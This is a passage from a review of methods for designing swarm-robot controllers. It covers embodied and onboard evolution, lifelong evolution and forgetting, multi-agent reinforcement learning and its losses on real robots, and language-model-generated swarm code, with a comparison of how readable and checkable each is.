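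There were no separate rounds of testing and breeding. Each robot kept a number called its energy, between 10 and 255, which rose by 127 when it reached the lamp and fell by 1 whenever it broadcast. With energy $E$, the robot's chances at each opportunity were roughly

$$P(\text{broadcast}) = \frac{E}{255}, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = 1 - \frac{E}{255}.$$

A robot at level 255 broadcast every time and accepted nothing. The level of a robot that had not found the lamp for a long while sank towards 10, where the robot broadcast about 4% of the time and accepted about 96% of what it received. Each broadcast carried one randomly chosen weight, either unchanged or raised or lowered by 1, and reached robots up to about 4 cm away. The sender did not need to know who, if anyone, received it, so lost messages did little harm.

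Every run lasted 140 minutes. In the six runs with evolution, all weights started at zero, so the robots did not move at first, and the researchers placed them close together so that they could exchange weights. Within 20 minutes the group was reaching the lamp about four times a minute. Eventually it did so more often than in six runs with weights that the researchers had tuned by hand. They put the probability that evolution was really better at 0.935, just short of the usual standard of 0.95, so it seems fair to say that the evolved weights were about as good as the hand-tuned ones, and perhaps better.

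The evolved robots often drove in loops, always turning the same way and tightening or loosening the curve depending on which sensor was brighter. The hand-written controller took a more direct path, swinging left and right towards the lamp. But the robots read their light sensors only at intervals, so they overshot when they swung at high speed. Loops worked at higher speeds. Watson and colleagues offer this as one of several possible explanations, all of which involve details that a simulator easily gets wrong.

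Each robot looked for the lamp by itself, so the task was not a collective one, and the other robots were mostly obstacles. Four weights with 16 possible values each allow 65,536 networks, about a third of the number that Gauci's group tried exhaustively in simulation. The experiment is good evidence that a population of physical robots can run an evolutionary algorithm without central control, but it provides little evidence about hard design problems.

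### Later groups

The physical experiments in the review were small. Simões and Dimond (2001) and Heinerman and co-workers (2016) each had six robots learning to avoid obstacles. O'Dowd and co-workers (2014) used ten e-pucks for foraging, and Bredeche and Montanier ran their algorithm on 20 robots without giving them a task. Silva and co-workers developed odNEAT, a version of NEAT in which each robot stores several networks. They applied it to navigation, gathering, surveillance and light seeking with groups of 2 to 20 robots, some simulated and some real. Groups of 100 or more, up to 4,000, were simulated, even though the method's main selling point is that it needs no simulator. The reviewers defend this on grounds of time and cost, and note that many of the researchers have also published work with real robots.

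By 2017, embodied evolution had solved versions of foraging, surveillance and navigation, though the review calls these results "of limited interest because of the simplicity of the tasks considered". Cooperation evolved easily among robots with similar controllers, but division of labour, with different controllers for different jobs, evolved only under very specific conditions.

Scoring is probably the most fundamental obstacle to harder collective tasks. In all the work with tasks that the review covers, each robot scores only itself, which may reward behaviour that is bad for the group. For example, if every robot heads for the largest food patch, each may do well while the group collects less than it could. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit exactly by averaging what a member adds over all the orders in which the team could have formed. To compute it, the robots would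 have to repeat the same mission with different members missing. The credit $G - G_{-i}$ that Gonzalez and colleagues gave their boats also requires comparing the group's performance with and without a given member. Such comparisons are possible during a simulated search but not for a swarm at work.

Physicists have recently begun to build a theory of this kind of learning, for instance in *Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter* (2025). *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) starts from robots that compare their performance with their neighbours' and tend to copy those that do better. It lists what the theory would need before it could describe a real swarm. Real robots push one another, and they move, remember and learn at comparable speeds, so the theory cannot treat learning as a slow background process. The controllers in its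 examples have one or a few parameters, while a neural network has many, and many different settings of them produce nearly the same behaviour. The paper also leaves open how often a robot should experiment for itself and how often it should copy.

### A swarm that carries its own simulator

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues fitted nine e-pucks with small computers powerful enough to simulate the whole group, so the search ran on the robots but the testing was simulated. Under the review's definition this is hardly embodied evolution, since the robots' real performance played no part in selection. The method does remove the need for the outside computer that off-line design relies on.

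The robots had to push a blue frisbee towards one end of an arena of 2 by 1.5 m. The score was the frisbee's speed in that direction as a fraction of a robot's top speed of 13 cm/s, so pushing it the wrong way gave a negative score. Each robot worked as follows:

1. Keep a population of 256 candidate controllers, and simulate each one for 60 seconds on the whole group.
2. Keep the best 64 unchanged, and replace about a quarter of the others with new candidates.
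3. Broadcast the best candidate, and swap the worst eight for good ones from other robots.
4. Every two minutes, load the current best candidate and drive with it.

In each 16-minute run, the nine robots together completed about 84 generations, or some 194,000 simulated trials, almost exactly the number that Hasselmann and colleagues allowed EvoStick.

The controllers were behaviour trees instead of neural networks. A behaviour tree is a branching list of conditions and actions that the robot runs through ten times a second, with each branch reporting success or failure to the one above it. One evolved tree had 134 parts. A program removed everything that could not affect the robot's behaviour, which left nine parts, few enough to read. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot drives in an anticlockwise circle until its camera detects something blue, then turns towards it. If the frisbee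 is straight ahead, the robot drives forward only when it is facing roughly the right way. A single robot with this rule often pushes the frisbee round in a circle, but in simulation two robots side by side kept correcting each other and pushed it steadily. Because the researchers understood the rule, they could alter it by hand, which improved performance in simulation by another 10%.

Across 20 runs, the average score on the real robots rose from about zero under the first controllers to 0.085 in the last two minutes, a genuine improvement in a quarter of an hour. In simulation, the final controllers averaged 0.21. Jones and colleagues compared the two scores run by run, found a significant difference in only two runs, and concluded that chance can account for the rest. This is too generous. The real scores are so noisy that a single run can hardly reveal a difference, but the average over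 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.025, and the gap of 0.12 is nearly five times that. In four of the runs, the frisbee ended up going backwards.

Part of the gap may be due to the robots running a mixture of controllers, since each robot selected its own. The rest looks like the usual drop in performance between simulation and reality, despite the researchers' precautions. They had fitted the simulator's friction and collisions to recorded pushes, added ten times the motion noise they had measured, and placed every evolved tree under a fixed collision-avoidance routine.

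The swarm also relied on outside help. Jones (2020), in *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, explains that a separate computer relayed the controllers between robots. Overhead cameras gave each robot its heading and its neighbours' positions, and someone carried the frisbee back to the middle whenever it reached an end wall. Robots of this type also cannot adapt to a change that their simulator does not contain. O'Dowd's e-pucks are the exception, because they evolved their simulator along with their controllers, but each simulated only a single robot.

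### When the task changes

Continuing to evolve after deployment is most useful when the task changes, but the swarm may then forget the old task. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulation, using a single ordinary NEAT population rather than one spread across the robots. Five simulated robots had 50 seconds to find boxes of a target colour and bring them to one edge of a 5 by 5 m arena. A correct pick-up earned one point, a delivery earned two, and a pick-up of the wrong colour lost one. The target was red for 200 generations, green for the next 200, and then red again.

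The best controller scored 24.5 points on red. After the switch to green, its successors reached the same level in less than half as many generations, and when the colour changed back to red, the population recovered its old score within 50 generations. Some of the skill, such as finding the drop-off edge, presumably carries over from one colour to the next.

The best green controller had nevertheless lost nearly all its ability to collect red boxes. To counter this, Leuzzi and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of every new controller,

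$$f'(x) = f(x) - \lambda\,\delta(x, x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the best controller from the previous task, $\delta$ measures how much two networks differ in their connections and weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high $\lambda$ keeps the new network close to the old one. The table gives average scores over five runs at the end of the green period.

| Controller tested | Score on green | Score on red |
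|---|---|---|
| Best on green, no penalty | 32.4 | 2.1 |
| Best on red in the same population | not reported | 14.6 |
| Best on green, same penalty in every run | 21.4 | 15.4 |
| Best on green, penalty tuned for each run | 28.5 | 19.5 |

So the population kept the old skill without any special measures, in controllers that were not the best at the current task. This is encouraging for embodied evolution, where the swarm is the population. But Leuzzi's populations had 300 members. Populations of 15 learned the first task so poorly that they had little to forget, and most of the physical groups in the review were smaller than that. The penalty also requires someone to know when the task has changed in order to save the reference controller, and tuning $\lambda$ for each run means repeating the run, which a swarm at work cannot do.

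### Time, noise and wear

The oldest objection to evolving on real robots is that testing is slow. EvoStick's 200,000 trials of three minutes each would take 20 e-pucks about 417 days of continuous running. Each of Leuzzi's 200-generation periods would take nearly a year. Mataric and Cliff calculated that one robot would need about five years to run 100 generations of 100 controllers, with each controller tested for 15 seconds in every combination of five conditions with four settings each. Watson and colleagues reply that 100 robots testing in parallel would take 18 days. Their reply holds as long as each robot can be scored separately, which is not possible in XOR-AGGREGATION.

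The usual compromise is to do most of the search in simulation. Watson and colleagues suggested evolving the controllers there first and using the robots only for the final adjustments. Jones and colleagues ran the simulation on the robots themselves. Both approaches bring back some of the dependence on simulators that embodied evolution was meant to avoid.

Scores on working robots are also noisy, because nobody puts the robots back to their starting positions between tests. A good controller that takes over in a crowded corner may score worse than a poor one that starts in the open. The review suggests retesting promising controllers, and notes that running similar controllers on several robots averages out some of the luck. Jones did something similar in simulation, keeping about four-fifths of the candidates from one generation to the next and testing each once per generation, so that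 good ones accumulated scores from several tests. With the same total number of trials, this reached a given score sooner, and ended higher, than testing every candidate eight times in a small population that was mostly replaced each generation.

Bad controllers can damage robots, and even good ones wear them out. With many robots, each spends less time on bad controllers, and the group can carry on when a few break down. A fixed safety routine like the one Jones and colleagues used also helps. Limited battery life is a harder problem. Watson and colleagues powered their robots through metal strips in the floor, which they admit would work only in laboratories and perhaps factories. On-board simulation uses so much power that Jones's robots lasted about an hour and a half. He dropped 9 of his 29 runs, three because batteries had run out and seven because of a poor wireless connection (one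 run had both problems).

### Approving a swarm that keeps changing

A controller developed off-line can be tested, approved and left unchanged, but a swarm that evolves while it works may behave differently a week after inspection. One of Jones's runs gives a small example. The robots pushed the frisbee in the right direction at 0.127 between the eighth and tenth minutes, then loaded new controllers and pushed it the wrong way at 0.055 for the next two minutes. Some of that difference is noise, but an inspector at the tenth minute would have approved controllers that were about to be replaced.

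The reviewers of embodied evolution accept that this is a problem, and that close supervision may be impossible in the places where adaptation is most useful. They suggest that robots might learn a model of what their users want from occasional feedback, or have ethical rules built in. Both ideas are still proposals. Readable controllers would make inspection quicker, but someone would still have to read each new one before the robots used it, and an automatic check could only catch faults its designers had thought of. Limiting what evolution can change, as with the fixed avoidance routine, seems the most practical option at present, because inspectors can test the fixed part once.

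Testing each robot alone would not be enough. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), which treats self-evolving swarms as a subject for future research, calls for "collective verification", so that a change that looks safe in one robot does not make the whole group unsafe. The frisbee tree is a harmless example of the problem. An inspector who tried it on a single robot would have seen the frisbee go round in circles and had no reason to expect what two robots did with it.

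## Reinforcement learning, generated code and evolved networks compared

The argument for letting an algorithm design each robot's rules is that a search needs only a score. Evolution and reinforcement learning are both ways to search. Language models can write a controller without a score, by turning a description of the task into a program. Anyone who wants an algorithm to design the rules therefore still has to choose a method.

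### A reward at every step

EvoStick gets one score per simulated run. If each of the 20 e-pucks in XOR-AGGREGATION sets its wheel speeds ten times a second, that score covers 36,000 decisions without separating the good ones from the bad. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for each step. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained two robots to fetch finished parts from two machines and carry them to a storage area. A robot earned 15 points for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it. It lost 25 when a collision began and 1 more for every step the collision lasted. Smaller rewards encouraged it to drive towards the machines and the storage area.

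The training algorithm was based on MAPPO, the multi-agent version of a standard method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A neural network called the actor controls the robot. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ be the probability that an actor with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ after observation $o$. Training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,A_t\Big],$$

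where $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better things went after step $t$ than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely the next time the robot observes something similar, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities.

The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates the total reward $V(s)$ still to come from situation $s$. In its simplest form,

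$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic expects 20 more points as a loaded robot nears the storage area. The robot delivers the part, earns 30, and the critic then expects 12 more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the advantage is 30 + 11.9 − 20 = 21.9, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the move.

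In a group, a robot's rewards also depend on what the other robots are doing, which it can only partly observe. MAPPO therefore gives the critic the observations of all the robots. The finished robots still fit the definition of a swarm, because only the training uses the critic, and the actor they carry runs on local observations. EvoStick similarly relies on central information, since its simulator counts the robots on each patch.

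### Where each method has the advantage

Gradients make it practical to train large networks. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, trained a network of about 140,000 weights to drive model cars, using about four million samples. EvoStick used 200,000 runs of two or three minutes to evolve a network with 50 weights on the e-puck tasks, which comes to between 240 and 360 million time steps. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and reinforcement learning does not always need so few samples. Each training run for the factory robots took 128 million simulated steps, and seven such runs took three and a half days on one graphics processor.

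Evolution scales badly with the number of weights. CMA-ES, for example, keeps one number for every pair of weights to track which changes work well together. It needs 1,275 numbers for EvoStick's network and nearly 10 billion for the network that drives the cars. Simpler variants keep one number per weight, but they still have to find good directions in a space with one dimension per weight.

The case for evolution is strongest when rewards come rarely or late. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps a second, a reward that arrives 15 seconds after an action counts for 5% of its value, so training gets little guidance about early decisions. An evolutionary score can count a reward in full whenever it comes, but this helps only if some candidates earn the reward and others don't. In the charging task of Gomes and colleagues, the score gave evolution almost no basis for choosing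 between candidates without the added term for energy.

Evolution also avoids the need to work out which robot earned the reward, as long as all the robots run the same controller. With reinforcement learning, a reward shared by 20 robots contains little information about any one robot's action, because the other 19 affected it too. The usual remedies are a critic that uses information from the whole group or separate rewards for each robot. Separate rewards suit events that one robot clearly caused, such as a delivery.

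Evolution can also search among controllers that have no gradient, such as finite-state machines and behaviour trees. A small change to a network's weight produces a small change in behaviour, but there is no small step from "stop" to "move towards the light", so designers who want these controllers usually rely on some form of trial and selection.

### What reinforcement learning lost on real robots

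Beerwerth and colleagues give the clearest measurement. Their cars are 22 cm long and drive on a road map with a large intersection, a motorway loop and slip roads. They trained controllers on the intersection alone, then ran them on the whole map without further training in three settings: the training simulator; a "digital twin", which is a simulation with a car model fitted to real driving data and with imperfect sensors and motors; and the real cars. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars.

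| Measure | Simulator | Digital twin | Real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Share of the distance driven outside the lane | 46% | 39% | 41% |
| Average distance from the lane's centre | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The three cars together covered about 40 m per run, so these rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions in all. Lane keeping, which a car does by itself, was poor everywhere and no worse on the real cars, but the real cars were worse at avoiding other cars. With five real cars, collisions were so frequent that the researchers limited the tests to three. The e-pucks with evolved networks also went wrong mostly where they crowded together.

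The settings differ in more than realism, however. In the simulator, the network's commands act directly on the car, while in the digital twin and on the real cars they pass through a program that smooths the path. Only the comparison between the twin and the real cars therefore isolates the effect of using real cars. The collision rate doubled from the twin to the real cars, but it varied so much from run to run that the difference is less than two standard errors.

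Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, report larger losses, though between two simulators rather than on hardware. Their robots drive under hollow blocks, lift them, and unfold ramps to reach a second floor. In one task, a team builds the letters TPX. In the other, two teams compete to build a two-storey structure, with enough material for only one structure. The researchers trained in a fast simulator where all robots act in lockstep, and tested in a slower one where a turn takes longer than a step forward, so robots finish their actions at different times. The success rate fell from 97% to 47% for building letters and from 73% to 43% for the competition.

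Zhao and colleagues recovered much of this by running the trained robots in the slower simulator, recording the situations they got into, and using 15 of these as starting points for further training in the fast one. Combined with random action failures during training, this raised the success rates in the slower simulator to 77% and 67%. They call the difference between the two simulators the "sim-to-real gap". They show the same tactics on the physical robots, such as carrying a block into the other team's area to get in its way, but give no success rate. Hand-written routines also helped the robots by blocking useless actions, for instance while a robot was lining up with a ramp.

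The factory robots came closer to normal working conditions. Each robot worked out its position from its own sensors, and there was no central coordinator. Abdalwhab and colleagues disabled the robots' arms, simulated the machines on a laptop and limited each run to one minute. In the simpler of two layouts, the robots fetched and delivered parts without collisions, apart from one light touch against a box. But the researchers ran each setting only once and give no figure for the overall loss.

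Their most useful finding is that a command rate that works well in simulation can be too fast for real robots. They had trained the network to issue 20 commands a second. In simulation, more frequent commands made the robots more efficient, up to 120 a second. On the real robots, 40 a second worked better than 20 in the single run of the simpler layout, but performance fell at higher rates, and 120 clearly reduced the number of parts moved. The laser scanners deliver only about 34 readings a second, so above that rate the network repeatedly acts on old readings. Communication and motor control add further delays that the simulator left out.

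### Matching the effects of actions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, reduced the loss by having the network choose from a short list of moves, such as "20 cm forward" or "turn left by 0.15 radians", instead of setting wheel speeds. A conventional feedback program on the robot then drives until the move is complete. Friction and weak motors matter much less because the program corrects for them. The researchers also trained the network on many different maps at once, and the real robots waited for one another before every move so that they acted in step, as in the simulator.

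Liu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between where an action takes the simulated robots and where it takes the real ones. If the expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the expected total reward differs between simulation and reality by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $L\varepsilon$ is 99, so even small errors per move could add up to a large loss. In the experiments, a move meant to cover 20 cm covered 19.4 cm on average with the feedback program, and between 13.4 and 14.5 cm with the three comparison methods. Of these, DR trains with randomly varied physics, and RMA and HIM adapt to the physics while driving.

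Two ground vehicles took part in four navigation tasks, with ten real runs for each method on each task. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or ran out of time.

| Method | Random goals | Field of obstacles | Narrow gate | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| DR | 70% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| RMA | 50% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| HIM | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

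Ten runs per task are too few to establish a method's success rate on any one task, but over all four tasks IDEA failed 4 times in 40 and the other methods between 19 and 26 times each. Liu and colleagues show the simulated success rates only as learning curves, so the exact loss from simulation to real robots is unknown. They also tested their three measures only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The waiting makes the robots slower, and one robot has to act as coordinator.

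Scheper and de Croon's quadrotor experiment gave similar evidence for evolved networks, so leaving the physics to a feedback program seems to help with both evolution and reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have tried IDEA's moves with an evolved network, though the short list of actions would suit one.

These experiments do not show whether gradient-trained networks transfer better than evolved ones. They used two or three vehicles, whereas the e-puck experiments used 20 robots. Most of the vehicles also had precise positions from overhead cameras or motion capture, or carried laser scanners, which gave them far more information than an e-puck's infrared sensors provide. A proper test would use MAPPO to train networks for the five e-puck tasks in the same simulator as EvoStick, then run both the MAPPO and EvoStick networks on the robots. No such experiment seems to have been published.

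### Evolution on top of supervised training

*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, from October 2026, sounds like a combination of the two approaches, but reinforcement learning supplies only the reward formula. Four simulated robots explore a corridor, each with one camera and no communication. The design has three stages:

1. A network learns to compress each camera image to 32 numbers, using about 45,000 simulated images.
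2. A second network, with 3,704 weights, learns from labelled examples to turn the 32 numbers into one of four commands: forward, left, right or stop.
3. Evolution varies those 3,704 weights. Each candidate drives all four robots for one run, and its score is the sum of the rewards: 5 for a step forward, 0.5 for a turn, −1 for a stop and −10 for a collision.

The weights are not updated using a gradient computed from the rewards. The researchers considered the supervised stage essential because nearly all random networks would do badly, leaving evolution without a direction. They also had to set the rewards by trial and error. When the reward for turning was too high, the robots spun on the spot, as the s-bots of Dorigo and colleagues had.

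In the study, the cross-entropy method, which tracks the average and spread of each weight among the best candidates, did better than CMA-ES in nearly every test. The CMA-ES version also penalised large weights, a form of the regularisation that Hasselmann and colleagues had recommended against overfitting. A moderate penalty worked better than a weak or strong one in the original corridor. With that penalty, the CMA-ES controller still coped worse with new corridors than the cross-entropy controller, which had no penalty. The penalty may not be the cause, because the search methods also differed.

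The benchmark was a hand-written controller that steers away from obstacles detected by a laser scanner. The table gives the average number of corridor sectors visited in 100 runs. The evolved result shown is from the better of the two evolved controllers.

| Test | Camera, evolved | Laser, hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Training corridor (22 sectors) | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Corridor with a corner (26) | 21.5 | 24.8 |
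| Corridor with an intersection (30) | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| Corridor with a narrow passage (33) | 22.5 | 31.2 |
| Narrow passage, 2 robots | 18.2 | 28.6 |
| Narrow passage, 8 robots | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| Narrow passage, 16 robots | 27.8 | 33.0 |

The differences in the training corridor and the corridor with an intersection could be due to chance. In all the other tests, including every change in group size, the laser controller performed significantly better. However, the evolved controller had fewer collisions between robots, and it visited slightly more sectors when the researchers added 10% noise to the sensors. They also report an average energy saving of 31%. In the training corridor, the whole saving comes from the sensor, since the camera uses 0.3 W and the scanner 2 W. The calculation leaves out the power needed to process the images.

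All the tests, including those with 16 robots, were run in simulation. The study doesn't give a fair comparison of evolution with hand design, because the two controllers used different sensors. It claims that evolution outperforms gradient methods in this setting but tests none, on the grounds that the limits on sensing and communication would make the comparison unfair. A swarm designer would want to know about those limits.

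### From an instruction to a running program

Ordinary users can't write a reward formula any more easily than a fitness function. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenSwarm*, replace both with an instruction in plain language. GenSwarm is a system of several language models, each with its own job. One of its demonstrations has robots surround a moving "prey" robot:

1. A person types the task: the robots should spread out evenly on a circle with a radius of 1 m around the prey.
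2. A language model turns this into a list of constraints, six in this case, such as a minimum distance from other robots.
3. It then lists the functions the program will need, giving only names and descriptions. Each function is either local, to run on every robot, or global, to run on a central control station.
4. Language models write the functions, starting with the simplest so that later ones can use them. A reviewing model compares each with its constraints, and an automatic check looks for coding errors.
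5. The program runs in simulation. A model that can interpret video watches a clip and suggests corrections. The user can comment as well, for instance by asking for a radius of 0.8 m.
6. The control station sends the program to all the robots over Wi-Fi.

Writing the code took about six minutes, installing everything on the robots took two, and a round of corrections took two. If the robots already have the supporting software, sending new code takes seconds.

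Ji and colleagues tested ten tasks, including gathering, flocking, covering an area and forming a line. They generated 100 programs from the instruction for each task, and 81% of the 1,000 programs succeeded. This measures how often the method produces a working design, which most studies of evolved controllers don't report. On six of the tasks, with a different language model, GenSwarm succeeded 74% of the time. Two earlier code-generation methods succeeded 40% and 31% of the time, even though the researchers excluded those methods' programs that failed to run. The language models were o1-mini and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

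The rates all come from simulation. Ji and colleagues also give demonstrations on real robots, but there a motion capture system replaced the robots' sensors and sent each robot information about its environment. The surrounding task isn't fully decentralised either, because the control station assigns each robot its place on the circle.

Some success criteria were also lenient. A gathering run counted as a success if every robot was within 1 m of its nearest neighbour. Ten pairs scattered across a large arena would pass, although this is how the simplest gathering rule fails. The formula also does not count collisions, although the instruction included avoiding them.

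### Code written while the swarm runs

Because GenSwarm writes new code in minutes, it can also replace a program after deployment. When the task changes, the user types a new instruction, and the control station writes new code and sends it to the robots. This makes GenSwarm an alternative to embodied evolution, but a person has to notice and describe the change, and every robot has to be within reach of the station. Ji and colleagues describe this ability but don't measure it. Their success rates cover tasks fixed in advance, not what the robots do during the six minutes it takes to write new code.

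The alternative is to have a language model on each robot make the decisions directly. Ji and colleagues decided against this because such decisions are hard to reproduce and explain, and because language models sometimes produce false information. A finished program also needs much less computing power, which matters for cheap robots.

### Is this hand specification again?

Generating code with a language model is clearly hand design in one respect, because it uses the same loop of trial and error. The model writes a rule for one robot, a person or a program watches the group in simulation, and the model revises the rule. Each attempt takes minutes instead of hours. The method also avoids one weakness of optimisation, because a program that nobody selected for its simulated score had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. As in any search, that protection would weaken if a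 designer generated 100 programs and kept the one with the best score.

But the instructions contain much of the design. For flocking, the user tells the robots to stay connected, move in step and keep at least half a metre apart. These are the three individual rules that researchers have used for flocking for decades. For the shape task, the instruction tells each robot to move to its own point. The hard step of turning a group goal into individual rules had already been done, partly in the instructions and probably partly in the text the models had trained on.

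Removing the video feedback lowered the success rate on the six tasks only from 74% to 71%, so nearly all the success came from the first version of the program. That is fine for familiar tasks but less promising for tasks where the interactions are hard to predict, such as Garzón Ramos and Birattari's, in which the designers had to discover by experiment how the sheep robots reacted to coloured lights. A language model could not deduce the colours from a description of that task. It would have to run experiments, and the search guided by a score did this better than people did.

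Generated code still needs a score, too. Ji and colleagues had to write one or two formulas for every task to find out whether the programs worked, and the gathering formula shows that writing one is no easier for a test than for a search. They suggest combining language models with reinforcement learning for harder tasks. No direct comparison seems to exist, though one would take little work, since a language model could write code for the same 20 e-pucks and five tasks that Hasselmann and colleagues used, limited to the same sensors.

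### Reading and checking a controller

Neural networks are usually the hardest controllers to read, but size matters more than type. Dorigo and colleagues could describe their s-bots' rule in a few sentences because the controller had only ten weights. A patient reader can still work through EvoStick's 50 direct connections and see which sensors slow which wheel. Nobody can do this with the 140,000 weights that drive the model cars, so the only way to check the controller is to run it. The cars still collided, although they were penalised for every collision during training.

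Chocolate's finite-state machines are readable because they are short and their behaviours have plain names. Jones's behaviour trees also became readable once a program had removed the parts that did nothing. Ji and colleagues argue that generated code is readable too, and call it "white-box". Its functions have descriptive names, and a user can change the radius of a circle by changing one number. But the code can be long, and reading it takes a programmer, who may not be the person who typed the instruction. Nobody seems to have compared how reliably people find faults in these kinds of controllers on the same task.

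Reading a controller shows what one robot will do in a given situation, but not what the group will do. Group behaviour was hard to predict even for the gathering rule with one threshold and for Gauci's four-number controller. The theorems about Dec-POMDPs hold whether a person, a search or a language model writes the rules.

Finite-state machines are easier to check formally because they have few enough states for model checking. No comparable calculation is practical for a large network. Ordinary programs fall in between, since automatic tools find coding errors, but a program without such errors can still make robots gather in the wrong place. GenSwarm's programs were all reviewed against their constraints and checked for errors before the trials, and about one in five still failed at the task.
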